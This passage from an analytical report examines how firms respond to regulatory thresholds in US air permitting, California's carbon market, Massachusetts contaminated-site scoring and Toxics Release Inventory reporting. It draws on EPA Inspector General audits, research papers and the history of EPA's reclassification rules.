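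### A cluster in permits and a cluster in emissions

The spike is in potential to emit (PTE), which the permit itself partly sets. Every synthetic minor permit written for 95 or 99 tons adds a plant to the spike, regardless of how much the plant actually emits.

The spike also includes plants whose owners bought smaller or cleaner equipment, and some that would have been just below 100 tons anyway. Ozaltun and colleagues don't separate plants with caps from naturally small ones, so their histograms don't show how much of the spike comes from plants with synthetic minor permits.

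A plant's potential to emit (PTE) can also change when closed equipment is removed from its permit. For example, a 2019 amendment to ExxonMobil's permit for a chemical plant in Baton Rouge removed emission sources from two synthetic rubber operations that had already shut down. Removing such sources lowers a plant's PTE, but its actual emissions fell earlier, when the equipment stopped running.

Among plants within 20 tons of the threshold on either side, actual emissions average roughly a fifth of potential to emit (PTE). The averages range from about 6 to 16 tons a year. A fifth of 100 tons would be 20, but the data include plants with lower thresholds, and an average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages. A ratio of one fifth isn't suspicious in itself, because PTE calculations assume that a plant runs around the clock at full output, and a plant that runs 40 hours a week operates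 for only 24% of the hours in a year.

The low ratio suggests that most synthetic minors just below the threshold emit much less than their permits allow. If half of the plants there were synthetic minors that used 80% of their allowance, and the rest emitted a fifth of their PTE, the average ratio would be 50%, far above what Ozaltun and colleagues found. The ratio could also be low because synthetic minors are rare just below the threshold, but that is hard to believe given how many EPA's Inspector General counted. When a plant emits much less than its cap, the cap removes little pollution today, and any benefit from limiting the plant's later growth wouldn't show up in current emissions.

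The economists read their evidence more favorably, writing in the conference abstract that the emissions graphs suggest "genuine changes in pollution, not merely strategic accounting." Actual emissions do appear to rise with PTE near the threshold. If the marginal plant in the model really built for 100 tons instead of 163, and emitted a fifth of its PTE either way, it would emit about 13 tons less each year.

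But the model assumes that last step by setting PTE equal to emissions times the constant ρ, so any plant that lowers its PTE must lower its emissions in the same proportion. A cap on unused capacity, however, lowers PTE without lowering emissions. The graphs can't rule this out because they compare different plants. A more direct test would compare a plant's emissions before and after it accepted a cap, and the data may well allow this, with about nine years of records per facility. Even that comparison would not account for the controls that the plant would have had to install as a major source.

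The permit records are good evidence that the threshold changes what owners ask for, and probably what they build. They are much weaker evidence that it makes the air cleaner, and we can't calculate from the spike how many tons of pollution the threshold prevented.

### A carbon threshold based on emissions

In California's carbon market, the threshold applies to actual emissions. A facility that emits 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent or more a year must hold permits for all of its emissions. Permit prices ranged from $10 to $22 over the period studied, so crossing the threshold adds $250,000 to $550,000 a year in costs, before any free permits. Spare capacity doesn't count, so a plant with idle equipment doesn't need a cap. A spike in the number of facilities just below this threshold would have to come from lower emissions, changes in how firms divide up their facilities,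 or misreporting.

In *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, Moudachirou Oumarou compares facilities' reported emissions in 2011, before the cap-and-trade market started, with those in 2013. In 2013, more facilities reported emissions just below 25,000 tons, and the number dropped at the cutoff. The clustering disappears when Oumarou keeps only facilities that were already in the 2011 data. Oumarou's explanation is that new plants can choose cleaner technology from the start, while existing plants would have to pay heavily to replace theirs. This is plausible and fits the idea that firms design plants around thresholds.

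The statistical support is weak, though. Oumarou's test for a break at the cutoff is significant in only four of the nine years from 2013 to 2021, and in two of those only at the 10% level. It isn't significant in 2013, the year shown in the graph. All four significant results are positive, which under the test's usual convention means more facilities just above the cutoff rather than just below it. Oumarou may have reversed the sign, but the paper doesn't explain it.

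A change in reporting rules is another possible cause. Under the California Air Resources Board's original rule, oil refineries had to report only if they emitted at least 25,000 tons. The board's *Resolution 10-43* then called for reports from facilities emitting 10,000 to 25,000 tons, partly so the state could monitor plants below the carbon market's threshold. Some of Oumarou's new entrants may therefore be existing plants that had just started to report. The share of facilities below the threshold rose by more than ten percentage points in 2012 alone, which seems fast for new construction.

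Oumarou's estimate of the economic cost is no more reliable. The estimated productivity gain from removing the exemption is 0.2% in the abstract but 0.02% in the table of results. The model used to produce both numbers has about 4% of firms below the threshold, compared with around 40% in the data.

Even reported emissions are only as reliable as the checks on them. The California Code of Regulations' *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements* let facilities below 25,000 tons file an abbreviated report, which no outside verifier has to check. A facility that emits more than 25,000 tons but reports 24,000 therefore avoids the routine check most likely to catch the error.

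### Whether plants can shape the number

A consultant paid by the plant usually calculates PTE, so an owner could also get below the threshold by persuading the consultant to produce a low estimate. Ozaltun and colleagues think PTE is hard, though not impossible, to manipulate because the calculation covers the plant unit by unit.

They look for manipulation by comparing potential to emit (PTE) with later emissions. If plants just below the threshold understated their PTE, their actual emissions should be high relative to it. Their graph of the ratio spans only 18 to 22%, so it shows no sign of large-scale cheating of this kind.

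The test could miss modest cheating. Suppose a plant with a true PTE of 110 tons reports 98 and emits 22. Its ratio is 22.4%, compared with 20% if it had reported its true PTE. If a quarter of the plants just below the threshold did this, the average ratio there would rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

The test also misses a low emission factor if the plant uses the same factor to calculate both PTE and reported emissions. A factor that lowers PTE from 104 tons to 97 also lowers reported emissions from 20.8 tons to 19.4, so the ratio stays at 20%. The economists take their emissions data from state inventories, which rely heavily on calculated figures for plants without continuous monitors. The test can therefore catch a plant that understates its hours or capacity, but it will often miss one that understates its emissions per hour.

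*Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation* (Marion and West, 2024) shows how contractors manipulated a severity score in a case where researchers could see the components of the score. It covers 11,347 contaminated sites in Massachusetts. From 1993 to 2014, whoever was responsible for a site had to hire a licensed contractor, who scored its severity on a state worksheet. A score of 350 or more generally brought closer government oversight and more expensive permits. Contractors often did the cleanup too, for a fixed price, so they could keep any savings. Some advertised their success in getting clients' sites into the less serious category.

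The density of scores was more than three times as high just below 350 as just above it. Marion and West estimate that contractors marked down about 40% of the sites whose true scores were between 350 and 399. Without the markdowns, over 20% more sites would have been in the more serious category.

On one line of the worksheet, contractors could add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions, at their discretion. They subtracted points at only 5.4% of all sites, but at nearly a quarter of those with final scores between 330 and 349 and at none of the 90 sites between 350 and 359. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this pattern. Setting the line to zero would remove almost two thirds of the bunching.

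These markdowns probably led to less thorough cleanups. Sites just above the line were about 31 percentage points more likely to reach the highest cleanup standard than sites just below it, which relied more on restrictions on land use. Weaker oversight may not explain the whole gap, since owners who wanted a cheap cleanup also had the most reason to seek a low score. Among sites with true scores in the range open to manipulation, 54% were marked down in poorer neighborhoods, compared with 28% in richer ones. In 2014 the state replaced the score with a short list of yes-or-no criteria, and the share of sites in the more serious category jumped.

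Marion and West also point to research by Esther Duflo and colleagues on industrial plants in India, where private auditors, chosen and paid by the plants, tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In a field experiment, giving the auditors incentives to report truthfully reduced both false readings and pollution. Emissions figures are evidently no harder to manipulate than hazard scores under this arrangement.

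Fudging should be less of a problem with American air permits than with the Massachusetts worksheet. A state agency reviews the PTE calculation and writes the permit, and the calculation has no line for subtracting 50 points at will. More importantly, a plant with plenty of spare capacity can legally lower its number by asking for a cap, so it has no reason to fudge the calculation. The owner of a contaminated site couldn't ask the state for a score of 349.

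A plant that expects to emit close to 100 tons has the strongest incentive to understate its emissions, since a cap would force it to cut production or install controls. Low average emissions near the threshold suggest that such plants are a minority, but their pollution matters most. Comparing emission factors would provide a closer equivalent of the Massachusetts evidence. If plants just below the threshold used systematically lower factors than other plants with the same equipment, the difference would be hard to explain by honest engineering. Ozaltun and colleagues haven't published such a comparison.

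## Audits of synthetic minor permits: whether the limits bind

A cap reduces pollution only if the plant keeps to it, and a list of permitted amounts can't show whether plants do. EPA's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, has examined synthetic minor permits twice. In 2021 the auditors looked at whether anyone could check the limits in a sample of natural gas permits. In 2024 they looked at whether regulators in Texas and the Los Angeles area knew which plants were just below the major-source threshold.

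### Thirty gas permits in Colorado and Oklahoma

For its 2021 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General chose natural gas extraction, where synthetic minors outnumber major sources nine to one. The auditors randomly selected eight facilities in each state, all at 80% or more of a major-source threshold. They compared every limit in the permits with EPA's guidance on practical enforceability, meaning whether an inspector can check the limit.

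The audit's totals are inconsistent. The summary page lists 16 permits and 529 limits, 102 of which lacked enough information to tell whether they were technically accurate. The body lists 30 permits at 16 facilities and 523 limits, 96 of which lacked that information. Both limit counts are six lower in the body, so the auditors may have dropped six limits without correcting the summary. The table uses the figures from the body.

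| Defect | Limits affected | Share of 523 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information to judge technical accuracy | 96 | 18% |
| Monitoring too weak to show that a control device worked as assumed | 55 | 11% |
| No stated method for determining compliance | 26 | 5% |
| Time period that did not follow the guidance | 25 | 5% |

A limit may have more than one defect, so the rows don't add up to a total. The auditors did not count record-keeping defects separately, but they noted that Oklahoma's individual permits for engines with catalysts required no monitoring or records beyond a quarterly test. Of the 30 permits, 23 departed from the guidance in some way.

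Some of these defects are clerical. Nine of the 25 time-period defects came from one Colorado permit whose writer forgot the rolling total, and 14 came from an Oklahoma template that gave limits in "tons per year". The 96 unsupported limits may be accurate, since the auditors objected only that the files lacked the evidence. One permit cited only "conservative" emission factors from the Texas environmental agency, with no indication of where to find them. The 55 limits with weak monitoring are more worrying, because a plant could exceed its limit without anyone noticing.

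Colorado and Oklahoma had each fully inspected all eight of their facilities at least once between 2015 and 2020, as EPA recommends, so infrequent inspections were not the problem there. But EPA did not routinely review the permits the inspectors worked from. Staff at the EPA regional office that covers Colorado told the auditors that overseeing minor sources was not their responsibility.

### A combustor assumed to destroy 95% of the vapor

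Many gas sites burn off VOCs in an enclosed combustor, and their permits usually assume that it destroys 95% of them. One site in the audit would emit 1,127 tons of VOCs a year without the combustor. At 95% efficiency it emits 56 tons, well below a 100-ton threshold for major sources, but it would cross that threshold if average efficiency fell below about 91%. At 60% efficiency it would emit 451 tons a year. About forty days at 60%, with the rest of the year at 95%, would push its annual total past 100 tons.

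Most of the permits required the operator to check that the combustor's pilot light was on and that there was no visible smoke. If the pilot light is out, nothing burns, and smoke is a sign of incomplete combustion. The auditors concluded that neither check measures the combustor's actual efficiency.

EPA's air office replied that engineers understand these devices well and that federal rules already require an initial test by the operator or certification by the manufacturer. The auditors accepted that continuous monitoring is also difficult at remote sites without electricity. Colorado officials said that operators' field tests show combustors reaching 95% efficiency most of the time, but that may not be enough for a site close to the threshold. The auditors calculated that at another facility, with permitted emissions of 95 tons, running one of its four combustors at 60% efficiency for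 six days would take the total just over 100 tons.

### Plants at 80% of the threshold

EPA calls a synthetic minor source an SM-80 if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 80% of a major-source threshold. With a 100-ton threshold, the range is 80 to just under 100 tons. With a 10-ton threshold, which applies to some pollutants around Los Angeles, it is 8 to just under 10 tons.

EPA's monitoring strategy groups SM-80s with major sources as the most environmentally significant plants. It asks state and local agencies to inspect SM-80s every five years and to send EPA a list of them every two years. Inspectors can't visit every small source often, so the strategy concentrates on SM-80s, which are fairly large polluters and could reach major-source levels after a modest failure.

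By EPA's count, 115 of 117 state and local agencies identify their SM-80s. The exceptions are the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers the Los Angeles area. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported on both in *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies ...* (2024).

In 2006, EPA's regional office counted about 200 SM-80s in Texas, and the Texas commission agreed. But the commission could not easily tell them apart from other synthetic minors without going back through its permit applications, and it left them out of its later monitoring plans. EPA recommended in 2013 that Texas identify them, and Texas refused. EPA's next review, in 2017, didn't raise the matter as a deficiency, and a Texas manager told the auditors that the commission took this to mean its practice was acceptable.

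The auditors had no list to work from, so they read 167 of Texas's roughly 66,000 minor-source files and found 18 plants that appeared to have been SM-80s at some point. The state did not visit 11 of them from 2017 through 2022. Texas could have far fewer SM-80s than the thousands these files would suggest if scaled up, because the auditors didn't draw a statistical sample.

South Coast told EPA that it had no SM-80s, but its permitting office gave the auditors a spreadsheet with 109 plants listed in a column for those with a potential to emit of at least 80% of a major-source threshold. The district calls such plants "conditionally exempt" and denies that they are SM-80s. EPA's enforcement staff had accepted the district's claim, even though permitting staff in the same regional office had reviewed 14 South Coast permits in 2016 and found ten SM-80s.

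South Coast had not inspected 27 of the 109 plants from 2016 through 2021. EPA's regional office objected that its database listed nine of the 27 as permanently closed, but South Coast had recorded inspections at five of those nine plants years after they had supposedly closed. Even by the auditors' count, the district inspected three quarters of the plants on time without calling them SM-80s. It's hard to say how much difference the label makes without a comparable figure for agencies that keep a list of SM-80s.

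### Replies and unfinished business

Texas responded that no statute or regulation requires it to track SM-80s. *EPA's Inspector General Criticizes Agency Oversight of California and Texas*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, also states that EPA's regulations don't require this. South Coast said it knew of no concrete direction from EPA to classify its plants as SM-80s. EPA stressed that its monitoring strategy is guidance, and denied that the two agencies' choices had weakened deterrence or exposed the public to more pollution.

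EPA's lawyers told the auditors that they knew of no provision that lets the agency require states to inspect SM-80s, although the agency could try to create such a requirement through a new rule. The auditors noted that EPA has broad legal powers to collect information, so requiring a list may be easier than requiring an inspection.

In September 2024, three senior EPA officials committed to actions on all nine of the 2024 recommendations (Uhlmann, Nance and Guzman, *Response to the Office of Inspector General Final Report*, 2024). A month later, Inspector General O'Donnell declared all nine "resolved" (*Response to Planned Corrective Actions for Office of Inspector General Report*, 2024). In audit terms, "resolved" means only that both sides agree on what EPA will do. EPA had also agreed to the five recommendations from 2021, after the auditors softened the one on combustors.

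The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025) reports the status of the recommendations as of May 31, 2025. "Open" in this table means EPA had not completed the agreed action. The deadlines are the ones EPA first agreed to.

| Audit | Recommendation | Deadline | Status, May 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1. Update guidance on documenting the accuracy of limits | October 2023 | open |
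| 2021 | 2. Review samples of synthetic minor permits at least every five years | October 2024 | open |
| 2021 | 3. Reconsider the monitoring rules for combustors | December 2024 | open |
| 2021 | 4. Put EPA's unwritten expectations into guidance | October 2024 | open |
| 2021 | 5. Find and correct states that skip public comment | December 2023 | open |
| 2024 | 1. Evaluate regional offices' oversight of states in depth | October 2028 | open |
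| 2024 | 2. Review California's largest air districts every five years | October 2025 | open |
| 2024 | 3. Hold managers accountable for following up state reviews | EPA called it complete | open |
| 2024 | 4. Determine whether EPA can require states to identify and inspect SM-80s | April 2025 | open |
| 2024 | 5. Define SM-80s and clarify what EPA expects | October 2025 | open |
| 2024 | 6. Train EPA staff on SM-80s | October 2025 | open |
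| 2024 | 7. Establish a complete list for Texas | April 2026 | not yet due |
| 2024 | 8. Confirm South Coast's list and have it report the data | October 2026 at the latest | not yet due |
| 2024 | 9. Collect South Coast's monitoring plan every two years | October 2026 | not yet due |

The Texas list depends on the fourth recommendation from 2024. If EPA decides that it lacks the authority to demand a list, or that doing so would be inappropriate, it will not pursue the matter. The recommendation on public comment may also lapse, because EPA's July 2026 proposal would drop the federal comment requirement for minor sources. Oklahoma, where the auditors found the problem, had already passed rules to introduce public comment in September 2021.

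### Evidence that plants exceed their limits

Neither audit measured how often plants exceed their limits. A poorly documented limit can still be accurate, and a plant may be in full compliance even if nobody has inspected it for ten years. The 2024 auditors didn't read the inspection reports, so they don't know whether the inspections found violations.

The 2021 audit does describe some measurements by others. In a 2014 study of eight oil and gas sites, EPA researchers found a combustor at one site running at 60% efficiency. Early results from a later study by EPA and Wyoming indicated that combustor efficiency may fall far below 95% for unknown periods. These readings from individual devices don't establish that any site exceeded its annual limit. The auditors say they chose Colorado and Oklahoma partly because the 2017 national emissions inventory showed many synthetic minors there with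 emissions potentially above major-source thresholds, but they don't say how many.

The best evidence that synthetic minor sources exceed their limits comes from the wood pellet industry. In 2018 the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, examined permits and emissions records for 21 US pellet plants. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the group found that seven plants had exceeded their permit limits and another four had permits that did not require necessary pollution controls. Most pellet plants were synthetic minors whose permits set only an emissions cap, such as 249 tons of VOCs a year, just under the 250-ton threshold. The group concluded that many large plants were exceeding that cap because their equipment emitted far more than the industry and state regulators had expected. An EPA official told the Inspector General's auditors that Louisiana had reopened two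 permits after further testing and was requiring those plants to get major-source permits.

One plant in three is a high rate of violation, but it probably doesn't carry over to boilers or asphalt plants, because pellet making was a new industry whose emissions regulators did not understand well. The way these plants went over their limits is more generally relevant. They could exceed the cap without cheating, because their calculations showed emissions below it until someone tested the equipment.

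A gas site's reported emissions can be misleading in the same way. If the site calculates them using the assumed 95%, the figure stays low even when the combustor is failing.

### Watching the plants nearest the threshold

Without the SM-80 category, a plant could escape most federal attention by lowering its permitted emissions from 101 tons to 99. The category adds an intermediate level of scrutiny in the range where plants bunch. These plants still avoid the controls and public process that apply to a major source, so most of the incentive to stay below the threshold remains.

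It makes sense to check plants near the threshold more closely because a small error can put them over it. A plant that calculates its emissions at 95 tons reaches a 100-ton threshold if the calculation is about 5% too low, while a plant at 50 tons reaches it only if its true emissions are twice the calculated figure.

But the calculated figure does not identify every plant that needs watching. The gas site at 56 tons would not count as an SM-80 on VOCs alone, although it stays below the threshold only because its combustor removes more than a thousand tons a year. A pellet plant that badly underestimates its emissions could also fall outside the category. Regulators could cover such cases by also checking what a plant would emit if its controls failed.

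The category also creates a small threshold of its own at 80%. An owner could avoid the extra inspections by asking for a cap of 79 tons. Few probably would, since an inspection every five years costs much less than major status and a lower cap leaves less room to grow.

To use a category like this, a regulator must keep usable records on plants below the main threshold, which is easiest to do when it issues the permit. Texas would have had to search old applications to find its SM-80s. South Coast's permitting office already had the figures and sent the auditors its spreadsheet within about six weeks of their first request.

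## Toxic air pollutants: plants that leave major-source status

The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that control standards for major sources of hazardous air pollutants (HAPs) often reduce a plant's emissions below the thresholds that made the standards apply. Those thresholds are 10 tons a year for any one HAP and 25 tons a year for all HAPs combined. Regulators then have to decide whether the plant may stop following the standards that reduced its emissions.

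Suppose a plant emits 40 tons a year of one hazardous air pollutant (HAP), and the standard requires it to destroy 95% of that with a thermal oxidizer, which burns pollutants out of the exhaust. That leaves 2 tons. If the owner then accepts an enforceable cap of 9.9 tons a year, the plant becomes an area source, meaning a plant below the HAP thresholds, and the 95% requirement no longer applies. Emissions may lawfully rise almost fivefold, from 2 tons to 9.9. The owner could turn the oxidizer down to destroy about 75% of the HAP, or switch it off for nearly eleven weeks a year.

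Other rules may prevent this. Some industries have HAP standards for area sources too, state limits on solvent vapors may still require the oxidizer, and the new permit may specifically require it. The dispute is about plants that would face no such requirement.

### Thirty years of reversals

EPA's first policy, set out in a May 1995 memo, let a plant avoid a HAP standard by accepting an emissions cap before the standard's first compliance date, as Associated Finishing did in Minnesota. After that date the standard applied permanently, however little the plant emitted. This policy became known as "once in, always in". According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification*, EPA acknowledged that the Clean Air Act set no deadline for switching, but the agency wanted to preserve the reductions that the standards had achieved. EPA meant the policy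 to be temporary but never finalized the replacement it proposed in 2007.

In January 2018, EPA withdrew the policy in another memo. The agency argued that Congress had defined a major source by what the plant emits or could emit, with no time limit, so a plant could leave major-source status whenever it fell below the threshold. Environmental groups sued, but a panel of the D.C. Circuit held in 2019 that the memo was not a final action the court could review.

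EPA put the 2018 position into its regulations in November 2020. It had also proposed criteria for which caps are enforceable enough to count, but postponed them. Plants could therefore leave major-source status before EPA had settled what their new permits had to contain.

President Biden ordered a review of the rule on his first day in office. In 2023, EPA proposed safeguards on the emissions of plants that reclassify, but its final rule, in September 2024, covered only the standards EPA relies on to control seven pollutants, including mercury and dioxin, that persist in the environment and build up in living things. A plant under one of those standards could still become an area source, but it had to keep meeting the standard.

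The 2024 rule lasted nine months. In May 2025, Congress voted to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn recent regulations by simple majority. President Trump signed the resolution on June 20. The Act bars EPA from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress authorizes it. EPA restored the 2020 text in the Federal Register (2026) on January 2.

| Period | Could the plant in the example leave the standard? |
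|---|---|
| May 1995 to January 2018 | only by taking its cap before the first compliance date |
| January 2018 to September 2024 | yes, at any time |
| September 2024 to June 2025 | yes, unless the standard was one of those for the seven persistent pollutants |
| Since June 2025 | yes, at any time |

The courts have not settled whether the Act allows this. States and environmental groups challenged the 2020 rule in January 2021, and their cases in the D.C. Circuit were still pending when the Harvard program updated its tracker in February 2026. In a related case, Sierra Club is challenging a 2015 rule in which EPA concluded that its existing standards satisfied its duty to regulate sources of the seven persistent pollutants. That case is on hold until the court decides the challenges to the 2020 rule. Sierra Club argues that the repeal of the 2024 rule gives it new grounds to sue.

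### Where 919 to 1,258 tons comes from

EPA's final rule, *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020), estimates that letting plants leave major-source status could add 919 to 1,258 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year nationwide. EPA's fact sheet, *Final Rule* (2020), states that this estimate is "not a projection", because nobody knew which plants would choose to leave.

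EPA looked at 72 of the 114 industries with major-source HAP standards and concluded that emissions would not change in 65 of them. In some, plants emit too much to get below the threshold, or area sources face the same standard as major ones. In others, plants comply by using low-HAP paints or dust filters, which EPA assumed they would keep using. The other seven industries use equipment that an operator can turn down, such as thermal oxidizers and scrubbers. EPA identified 128 plants in those seven industries that could leave major-source status and let their emissions rise. These plants were about 8% of the 1,614 in the 72 industries that already emitted less than 75% of the threshold.

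*Documentation of the illustrative emissions analysis*, an EPA memo by Conner (2020), contains the arithmetic. Conner assumed that each of the 128 plants would let its emissions rise only to 75% of the threshold, as a safety margin. That is 7.5 tons of one HAP or 18.75 tons of all HAPs. If a plant emitted less than a ton, she generally limited the rise to tenfold. These assumptions give 919 to 956 tons, or a little over seven tons per plant. The top of EPA's range adds 302 tons from plants that might switch to paints containing more HAPs. Of about 40 reclassified plants that relied on low-HAP paints, one had asked to switch, so Conner assumed that 2.5% of similar plants, or 27, would do the same.

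EPA calls its assumptions conservative, meaning that they probably overstate the increase, but some understate it. Where she could, Conner measured the increase from what the standard allowed a plant to emit, which may be more than it actually emitted. If a plant was allowed 5 tons but emitted 2, a rise to 7.5 tons counts as an increase of 2.5 tons rather than 5.5. The estimate also leaves out 42 industries and considers only the main activity at each plant.

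The final rule also gives a lower net increase of 692 to 729 tons. To get it, EPA subtracted 227 tons of permitted emissions that some plants would give up by accepting caps. Those plants already emitted far less than their permits allowed, so giving up the unused part would not make the air any cleaner. (Conner's memo subtracts 193 tons instead and arrives at 726 to 763.)

Some opponents assumed in their comments that every plant below the threshold would leave major-source status and then emit the full 10 or 25 tons. Conner objected that many plants would gain too little from leaving, that other rules would still limit them, and that some would have to multiply their emissions by more than 100 to emit that much. A local estimate in Environmental Defense Fund's *Pruitt's Air Toxics Loophole Could Mean Sharp Increase in Air Pollution* seems to rest on the same kind of assumption. The group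 identified 18 eligible plants around Houston whose combined emissions could reach 450 tons a year, almost two and a half times their 2014 level. That is exactly 25 tons per plant, so it is best read as an upper limit. The implied increase of roughly 270 tons is more than a fifth of EPA's highest figure for the whole country.

The two sides disagree about the safety margin, but the estimate depends much more on how many plants would increase their emissions. If the 128 plants in EPA's estimate increased their emissions all the way to the threshold, they would add at most another 800 tons. If all 1,614 plants increased theirs by seven tons each, the total increase would exceed 11,000 tons. EPA's estimate therefore depends mainly on its judgment that 92% of the 1,614 plants could not, or would not, loosen their controls.

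### The first 69 plants to leave

EPA knew of 69 plants that had left major-source status or were leaving it between January 2018 and February 2020, about 1% of the 7,183 major sources it estimated were subject to hazardous air pollutant standards. Torres (2020), in *Review of Reclassification Actions*, went through the 69 plants' permits. Forty-five of the plants were coating operations, such as furniture makers and boatyards. Fourteen of the 69 could no longer physically reach the threshold, mostly because they had removed equipment or changed their processes. The other 55 relied on enforceable limits, which 15 of them already had before 2018.

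Most of these plants did not need to cut their emissions to qualify. Torres found 2017 emissions data for 56 of them, and 55 were already below the threshold that year, before EPA changed its policy.

Torres expected no increase at 68 of the 69, generally because their permits still required the controls or low-HAP materials they had used as major sources, or because they had shut down the equipment concerned. The exception was Emerald Transformer in Kansas, which reported 0.01 tons of HAPs in 2017. In its application to become an area source, it also asked to switch from water-based to solvent-based coatings, which could raise its emissions by as much as 18.75 tons a year. As a major source, it would have needed a control device for that switch.

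EPA also credits reclassification with a cut of 78.8 tons a year at three Midwestern power plants, but the 2018 policy can't have caused it. The figure compares emissions in 2014 with those in 2017, when "once in, always in" was still in force. One of the three, in Holland, Michigan, had stopped operating its coal-burning plant in 2016. The cuts did make it possible for these plants to leave major-source status.

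Torres's review covers what the new permits required but not what the plants emitted afterwards. EPA does not appear to have published a follow-up on emissions. Plants that reclassify have had to notify EPA electronically since January 2021, and the notices are public. A researcher could match these notices with later emissions inventories and look for plants whose emissions rose from 2 tons toward 10.

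### Does the way out reward reductions?

Companies told EPA that "once in, always in" discouraged major sources from cutting emissions. A plant that could cut its emissions from 12 tons to 9 would have kept the same obligations, so it had less reason to pay for the change. The small firms in Minnesota that dropped plans to cut pollution are evidence for this argument.

Tasman Leather, a Maine company, emitted more than 10 tons of a single HAP in 2017. It found substitutes for nearly all the HAPs in its leather finishing and asked to be reclassified in 2019. Its new permit required the substitutes, and both its actual and potential emissions fell below the threshold. Torres doesn't establish that the company would have kept the old chemicals if it had been unable to leave major-source status, but industry says the policy encourages this kind of change.

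Few plants are in that position, though. The incentive works on plants still above the threshold but close enough to get below it at a reasonable cost. EPA estimated that plants emitting between 75% and 125% of the threshold might cut a total of 183 tons to leave major-source status. Its estimate of the possible increase from other plants is five to seven times as large. Both figures are illustrative, but they come from the same analysis.

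The option to leave major-source status gives a plant already down to 2 tons no reason to cut emissions further. The plant saves money by leaving, even though the standard had already forced it to make the reduction, and it is then allowed to emit more than before.

### Do controls lapse?

Opponents argue that plants will save money by running their controls less. In comments on the 2020 rule, some predicted that plants would turn their controls off for several months a year, as the plant in the example could. The Joint Environmental Petitioners, a coalition of environmental groups, also objected that permit caps have no connection to the technology and health standards in section 112. A cap of 9.9 tons is based on the threshold, not on what good equipment can achieve or how much pollution the neighbors can safely breathe.

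In its proposal for the 2020 rule, EPA said it did not expect plants to stop running their controls. Other commenters argued that a plant that had already paid for controls was unlikely to remove them, especially if its new status depended on an enforceable limit. Their argument is more convincing for low-HAP paints than for a thermal oxidizer. A factory that has rebuilt its paint line around powder coating would have to pay to change back, while a plant that turns off an oxidizer saves fuel. EPA left the matter open in the final rule when it postponed its decision on which caps are enforceable enough to count.

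The early permits support EPA's position. About twenty of the 69 plants relied on oxidizers, flares, scrubbers or similar devices, and Torres found none whose new permit let it stop using them. But with only about twenty plants, finding no cases would be consistent with a true rate of one in seven, even if the plants had been a random sample. These plants were also the first to leave major-source status, when the policy was new and under legal challenge, and later applicants may ask for more lenient terms.

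Weaker monitoring may be a bigger problem than permits that openly allow higher emissions. Citgo's gasoline terminal in Hillsborough County, Florida, burns off vapor in a combustor. Its new permit dropped the requirement to monitor the combustor's temperature continuously. The terminal must now monitor the pilot flame and test the combustor once a year. Torres judged this sufficient and argued more generally that monitoring requirements "do not change emissions". But a lit pilot doesn't show how well a combustor is working, and an annual test can miss months of poor performance.

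EPA could let plants change status but require them to keep their old level of control. Nearly all of the first 69 permits did something close to this, though no federal rule required it. The requirement would also leave most of EPA's expected savings in place, because EPA counted only the reduced work of monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. It estimated savings of $90.6 million a year, or roughly $38,000 per plant, if every plant below 75% of the threshold reclassified. But operators and inspectors would rely on some of that work to find out that an oxidizer had stopped destroying 95% of the pollutant.

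## Toxic release reporting in Massachusetts: chemicals that drop below the cutoff

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a national register of toxic pollution from industrial sites. Plants above its thresholds must tell EPA how much they release, and EPA publishes the amounts. The program doesn't limit releases, so a plant below the thresholds has no obligations under it. TRI also keeps no record of such plants, whereas a plant with a synthetic minor air permit appears in a state's files along with its limit.

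Congress created the inventory in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. EPA has used it to rank states and industries, and campaign groups use it to list the worst polluters. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, which some researchers took as evidence that disclosure reduces pollution.

### Who has to report

EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) sets out the tests. A plant must be in a covered industry and have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, or 20,000 working hours a year. It then has to report on any listed chemical that exceeds one of three thresholds in a calendar year:

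- 25,000 pounds manufactured, which includes importing the chemical or creating it as a by-product
- 25,000 pounds processed, for example by mixing it into a product for sale
- 10,000 pounds "otherwise used", for example as a cleaning solvent

A plant does not add the three quantities together. In one of EPA's examples, a plant processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical and otherwise uses 6,000, and does not have to report it. Another plant processes 22,000 pounds and otherwise uses 16,000. The 16,000 pounds exceed the 10,000-pound threshold for otherwise using a chemical, so the plant must report all its releases of that chemical, including those from processing.

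A plant's total also depends on when it adds a chemical. In a refrigeration system that holds 15,000 pounds of ammonia, only the ammonia added during the year counts toward the threshold. Adding 2,000 pounds leaves the plant below it, while a complete refill puts the plant over. If the owner could spread that refill over two calendar years, the plant would stay below the threshold in both.

EPA estimates that a report takes 22 to 36 hours to prepare, a tiny burden compared with that of becoming a major source of air pollution. Publicity may matter more than the paperwork. At a 2004 EPA workshop, the consultant Elizabeth David described interviews with 100 Wisconsin firms in the 1990s. The firms' main reason for cutting pollution was to comply with regulations, and their second was their ranking in the inventory.

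### How a release disappears

The thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant uses, but the inventory publishes the amount it releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent. A treatment unit destroys 4,400 pounds, and the other 6,000 evaporate. The next year the factory uses 500 pounds less, all of it from the part that was treated. Its use falls to 9,900 pounds, so it no longer has to report. The same amount evaporates, but the public data go from 6,000 pounds to a blank.

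A blank becomes a zero as soon as someone adds up the plant's chemicals. In symbols,

reported total = Σ rᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is the plant's actual release of chemical i, and rᵢ is 1 if the plant is over a threshold for that chemical and 0 if it is not. The reported total equals the true total only if the plant releases nothing of the chemicals it doesn't report. The resulting error is called truncation bias. It can make a plant seem cleaner than it was the year before, or cleaner than a neighbor that uses slightly more.

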